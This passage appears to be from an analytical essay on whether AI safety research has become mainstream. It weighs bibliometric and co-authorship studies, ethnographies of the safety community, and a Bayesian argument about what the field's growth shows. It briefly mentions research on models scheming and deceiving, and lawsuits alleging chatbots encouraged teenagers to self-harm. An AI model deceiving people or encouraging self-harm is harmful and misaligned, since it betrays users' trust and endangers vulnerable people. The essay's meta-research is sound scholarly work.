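Safety may also have grown by moving closer to AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as discrimination. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. It converted each title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how similar the two groups were in each year. The groups have grown more alike, mostly because safety papers have moved towards ethics.

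AI ethics and AI safety researchers now share concerns about explaining models, misleading benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use, though often for different reasons. For example, ethics researchers may want an explanation so that someone refused a loan can appeal, while safety researchers may want one to help them monitor a model.

This trend needs careful interpretation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike. They took the ethics papers from two specialist conferences and most of the safety papers from a list of research groups, many of them dedicated safety organisations. The comparison therefore reflects the existing safety community more than the newcomers.

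Researchers can also use similar language without working together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller looked at who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers on safety or ethics. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field.

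The overall figure of 83.1% makes the divide look wider than it is. About 51% of the authors in the network are "mixed", meaning their papers contain keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of collaborations involving a safety author stay within safety and 68.2% of those involving an ethics author stay within ethics. These percentages produce 83.1% only if every collaboration is within safety, within ethics or directly between the two, so the calculation must leave out the mixed authors or assign each of them to one side. But a single stray keyword can make an author mixed, so the 51% probably overstates how many people work seriously on both.

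Roytburg and Miller also say that the links between safety and ethics research depend on a handful of people, but their comparison with random labels weakens this claim. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics authors. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a common pattern in research collaboration, in which a few people write papers with many others.

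Co-authorship chains give better evidence of a divide, though a moderate one. A chain of at most five co-author links connects 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random.

We can't tell from any of these figures whether safety is isolated from machine learning as a whole, because the network contains only safety and ethics papers. A safety author who usually works with specialists in image recognition would appear to have few outside connections. Putting all 102,329 papers back into the network would show how much safety authors collaborate with everyone else, which matters more for mainstreaming than their ties to ethics.

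Interviews suggest that the remaining barriers are partly social. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), experts in both fields described similar goals but had trouble finding the right people to work with. They valued the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI as a meeting place, but felt it leaned towards safety because "the safety groups have money and presence".

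Ahmed and colleagues offer a different account of what has spread. They studied online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, and argue that together these sustain a single community with shared moral convictions and ways of producing knowledge. Its ideas come largely from effective altruism and concern for the long-term future, and its members take them into companies, universities and policy organisations.

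*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which describes itself as an ethnography, draws attention to the community's close networks, reliance on reputation and risk of groupthink. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the related criticism that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside academia and may have lost some of academia's strengths.

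An ethnography can show how a community recruits and persuades people, but not how many of the 804 unlinked papers from 2026 resulted from that. The papers' subjects would offer a clue. If the community's ideas were spreading through its members, unlinked papers should cover scheming, oversight and control about as often as linked ones do. They should lean towards robustness, interpretability and attacks on chatbots if ordinary researchers were taking up safety for their own reasons. The tracker's data contain both the links and the subjects, so anyone could make the comparison in an afternoon.

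### From acceptance to truth

Suppose that safety really has become mainstream. Whether that makes the underlying worries more likely to be correct depends on how often the same growth would have happened if they were mistaken. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this exact:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the growth if the worry is correct / chance of the growth if it is mistaken)

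Suppose someone thinks a worry has a 20% chance of being correct, which is odds of 1 to 4. She thinks the observed growth had a 90% chance of happening if the worry is correct and a 60% chance if it is mistaken. The ratio of those chances is 1.5, so she should multiply her odds by 1.5, which raises her probability to about 27%. If she thought growth had only a 30% chance if the worry is mistaken, her probability would rise to about 43%. These numbers are invented, but every alternative explanation for the growth brings the ratio closer to 1.

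Funding is one such explanation, since a foundation can pay for clubs and fellowships whether or not its fears are justified. Another is fashion, because language models became the most popular subject in machine learning and many researchers looked for something publishable to do with them. Popular culture may also have helped. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot*, a forum post about the safety movement's record, points out that films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* spread the idea of dangerous machines decades ago. Rapid progress in AI might therefore have brought the subject into public debate without the movement's help.

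A real incident is itself evidence for a worry about AI, but only for the worry it concerns, and harm doesn't reliably lead to research. Strauss and colleagues cite lawsuits alleging that Character.ai's chatbots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, and nearly 30 copyright suits against model developers. Yet only 4% of the company papers in their sample, and 6% of the university papers, dealt with persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses or similar high-stakes problems. These shares would be larger if paper counts closely followed documented harm.

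The number of safety papers is not strong evidence of whether the worries are correct. If 999 papers were strong evidence for the worries, the nine that the conferences published in 2019 would have been evidence that the worries were baseless. Likewise, the tracker's 34 papers on scheming and deception would be evidence that models seldom deceive anyone. Few people would accept either conclusion, since a small count may only mean that little research has been done.

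Reviewers from outside the safety organisations have examined hundreds of these papers and found the questions clear enough to study and the methods good enough to publish, which is some evidence against the old complaint that the subject is only speculation. Acceptance is much weaker evidence about the likelihood of a catastrophe, because the papers mostly concern problems that exist whether or not one is likely. A test of how easily someone can bypass a model's safety training is better evidence about that safeguard than the number of papers on safeguards.

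Asking researchers what they believe avoids having to guess it from their publications. Karanam, of University College London, reports that her team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worries them and heard "a very different story" from the warnings of extinction in the headlines. But researchers can follow fashion in their survey answers too. A more informative survey would question the same people every year, record who had changed their mind, and ask which result or event had persuaded them.
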